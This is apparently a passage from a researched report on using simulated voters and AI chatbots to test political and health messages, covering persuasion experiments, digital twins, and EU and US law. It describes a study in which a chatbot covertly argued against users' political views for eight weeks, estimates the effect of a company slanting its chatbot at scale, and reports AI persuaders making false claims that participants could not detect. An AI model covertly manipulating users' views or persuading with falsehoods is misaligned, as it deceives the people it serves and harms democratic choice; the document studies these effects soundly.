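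Another risk of testing simulators on published experiments is that the model has memorised the results. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) examines an experiment that told Americans that 79% of their fellow citizens think people should try to fight global warming. Claude Sonnet recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts. A campaign's new messages have no published results to memorise, so a simulator that scored well on published experiments could do worse on them.

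*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that even perfect agreement with survey answers can't show that simulated people predict behaviour, because people often don't do what they say they will. For example, the message that leads the most simulated people to say they will vote may not be the one that gets the most real people to vote.

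### How persuasive AI is in conversation

A language model can argue with each voter separately instead of delivering a fixed message, and research on such conversations has found much larger effects than Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues found for advertisements. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in one experiment before the 2024 American election, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries where a candidate's opponents often shifted by 10 points or more.

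The most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, and the researchers didn't tell them which. In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

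The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI beat them by 4.6 points. The AI also beat professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points. The researchers then let 43 debaters study the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't improve their results by a statistically reliable amount.

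Speed seems to explain the AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness across humans and AI. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants could hardly tell when they weren't.

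That last result matters for automatic message selection. If 20 of the 100 messages contain a false claim and are as persuasive as the others, the simulator will rank one of them highest about a fifth of the time, and the procedure won't remove it unless somebody checks the facts.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This shows that AI can change small decisions about money as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated.

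Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

The conversations would also be excellent training material for a simulated audience, since they record what each persuader wrote and how much the participant's opinion changed. The researchers have withheld most of the transcripts, partly because anyone could use them to train a more persuasive AI. More generally, data that makes a simulated audience more accurate also makes it more useful to a manipulator.

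### Getting people to listen

Participants in all these experiments were paid to take part in a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

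Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users read an argument to the end.

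Their result is reassuring about persuasion that depends on the user raising a subject, but less so about a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Covert argument that reached everybody would change more minds in total than open political conversations if fewer than about one person in 20 agreed to have one, because 21 points among 5% of people is about 1 point overall. A point is about six times Kennedy's margin in the popular vote, although views on an economic policy aren't votes. A company that slanted its chatbot for eight weeks would also risk discovery.

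Attention is the main obstacle for campaigns too. A study of political chatbots, summarised by PsyPost, concludes that the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to engage with the chatbots substantially limits their impact. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if such persuasive technology worked outside experiments, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it with visible results, and finds no evidence that they are. The lack of visible results is weaker evidence about covert operations, which try to stay hidden. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also doubts that AI's ability to persuade will translate easily into real influence.

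Simulated voters make this problem easy to overlook, because an agent reads every message the software gives it. Suppose 2% of recipients read one message and it persuades 10% of those readers, while 8% read a duller message with a better opening line and it persuades 5% of them. The duller message persuades twice as many recipients, 0.4% against 0.2%, but the other would score higher with a simulated panel. A campaign would also need to simulate whether people read each message, and Jung and An's results suggest that this requires records of what real people opened.

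### What a copy of each voter would add

Digital twins should have an advantage over a simulated crowd in tailoring messages, since a campaign could send each voter the message that worked best on that voter's twin.

The largest experiments found only small gains from tailoring messages to individuals. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and other colleagues, included 91,000 persuasive conversations. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to increased its effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Putting more information into the messages had a much larger effect. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) likewise expects AI to influence politics mainly by generating large volumes of plausible claims rather than by profiling individuals.

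Other results are more favourable to tailoring. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's personality or politics were significantly more influential than generic ones, including in how much people would pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) mentions an experiment in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it knew its opponent's demographics, but also cites large studies that found little benefit over a strong generic prompt. The findings probably differ mainly because tailoring looks better against a weak generic message than against the best one available.

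None of this research gave the persuader a twin built from a two-hour interview, so the small gains don't rule out larger ones. The formula for choosing messages gives a rough estimate of the gain. Suppose a person's reaction to each message differs from the average reaction by 1 point, and the twin predicts these differences with a correlation of 0.2, the average for Columbia's twins on new questions. Choosing the best of 100 messages for each voter would add 2.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.5 points, about as much as simple personalisation already adds.

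Even that is probably generous, because Columbia's 0.2 measures how well twins predict answers, and predicting how one person's reaction differs from everybody else's is harder. Most of the group differences that Stanford's twins showed in experiments didn't appear in people, so a campaign that relied on those differences might send many voters a worse message than the one that works best on average.

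Tailoring the style of an argument may not help much either. PsyPost (2026) summarises an experiment in which an AI presented the same facts in different ways, such as asking reflective questions instead of debating. Participants moved 2.5 to 4 points towards the opposing view whichever style the AI used. If style makes so little difference on average, a twin would have to detect differences between individuals that mostly cancel out, and nobody has shown that it can.

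### Aaru, Simile and the law

In 2024 Aaru's simulated voters favoured Kamala Harris for president, and Donald Trump won. Critics of simulation often cite this miss, though polls of real people also showed a close race and many had Harris slightly ahead. A single right or wrong forecast is weak evidence, because a random guess would pick the winner of a two-way race half the time. Comparing errors in every state, as Pool and Abelson did, would be more informative. A campaign would also mostly want to buy help choosing a message, which is a different task from forecasting the winner.

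Simile has largely stayed out of this market, and Park wants guardrails in place before it goes further. Those guardrails would have to restrict who uses the product and for what, because a pharmacy testing two reminders on simulated Spanish-speaking caregivers in Texas would use the same functions as a party testing two attacks on its opponent.

European law would restrict some political uses. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Picking the most convincing of 100 honest messages would hardly fall under this ban. The Act also classes systems meant to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026,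 but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

The high-risk category excludes systems whose output voters don't encounter directly, such as tools for organising or optimising a campaign's administration and logistics. With a simulated panel, voters would see the winning message but never the simulator's rankings. A company could therefore argue that its simulator is exempt, although choosing what to tell voters is very different from the administrative and logistical work given as examples.

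A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, is stricter about targeting individuals. Political advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people supplied it themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It also bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or ethnicity. These rules would make it hard for a campaign to send each voter the advertisement that worked best on the voter's simulated twin, since a useful twin would probably include the voter's political opinions. The campaign could still test advertisements on a simulated crowd and show everyone the one that worked best.

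American law leaves campaigns much freer. The Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 not to write new rules for AI in campaign advertisements, and said that the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applies regardless of the technology. The Federal Communications Commission treats AI-generated voices in automated calls as artificial voices, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. More than 20 states also restrict deceptive AI-generated images or recordings of candidates, or require labels on them. These rules all concern what voters see and hear, and don't require a campaign to reveal that it chose its message with a simulator. The constitutional protection of political speech would make it hard to ban using simulators this way.

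Cheap simulation could help poorer candidates, who can't pay for a survey of 25,000 people. But Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues point out that better advertisements are worth most to campaigns that can afford to show them widely. If a better message wins one extra vote per 10,000 people reached, a candidate who reaches ten million people gains 1,000 votes, while one who reaches 100,000 gains ten.

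### Health messages and draft policies

The same method can serve purposes that most people would welcome, such as vaccination reminders. Suppose a health service plans to remind a million people, about half of whom would normally come. If the effects of 100 possible reminders have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and a simulator's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with those effects, the reminder it ranks highest would bring in about 7,500 more people than a typical one. The service could do better by first sending each of the simulator's top ten reminders to 2,500 people and counting who turns up. Sending the most successful one to everyone else would bring the gain over a typical reminder to about 15,000 people.

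Health services are better placed than political campaigns to test messages on simulated people safely. They can observe whether someone came for a vaccination, whereas the secret ballot hides how anyone voted. They can also publish the messages and the results, since no opponent gains from them. Doctors would still have to check every claim, because a reminder that exaggerates the danger of the disease might score best in the simulation.

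Conversations may help too. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which talking to an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted. A public health agency could rehearse such conversations with simulated sceptics to find objections it can't answer well, then have experts prepare answers.

A government could also test how people will react to a new policy. It might show agents a draft letter about a change to disability benefits and ask what they would do next. If several miss the deadline because it appears only on the second page, an official can confirm the problem by looking at the letter. The official has no such way to check a simulated finding that 62% of claimants think the change is fair, so the agents are more useful for finding faults in the letter than for measuring support.

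The agents will miss some faults, though, if they are as well informed as Columbia's digital twins were. A letter that every agent understands may still confuse many of the people who depend on the benefit, so the government should ask some of those people to read it before it goes out.
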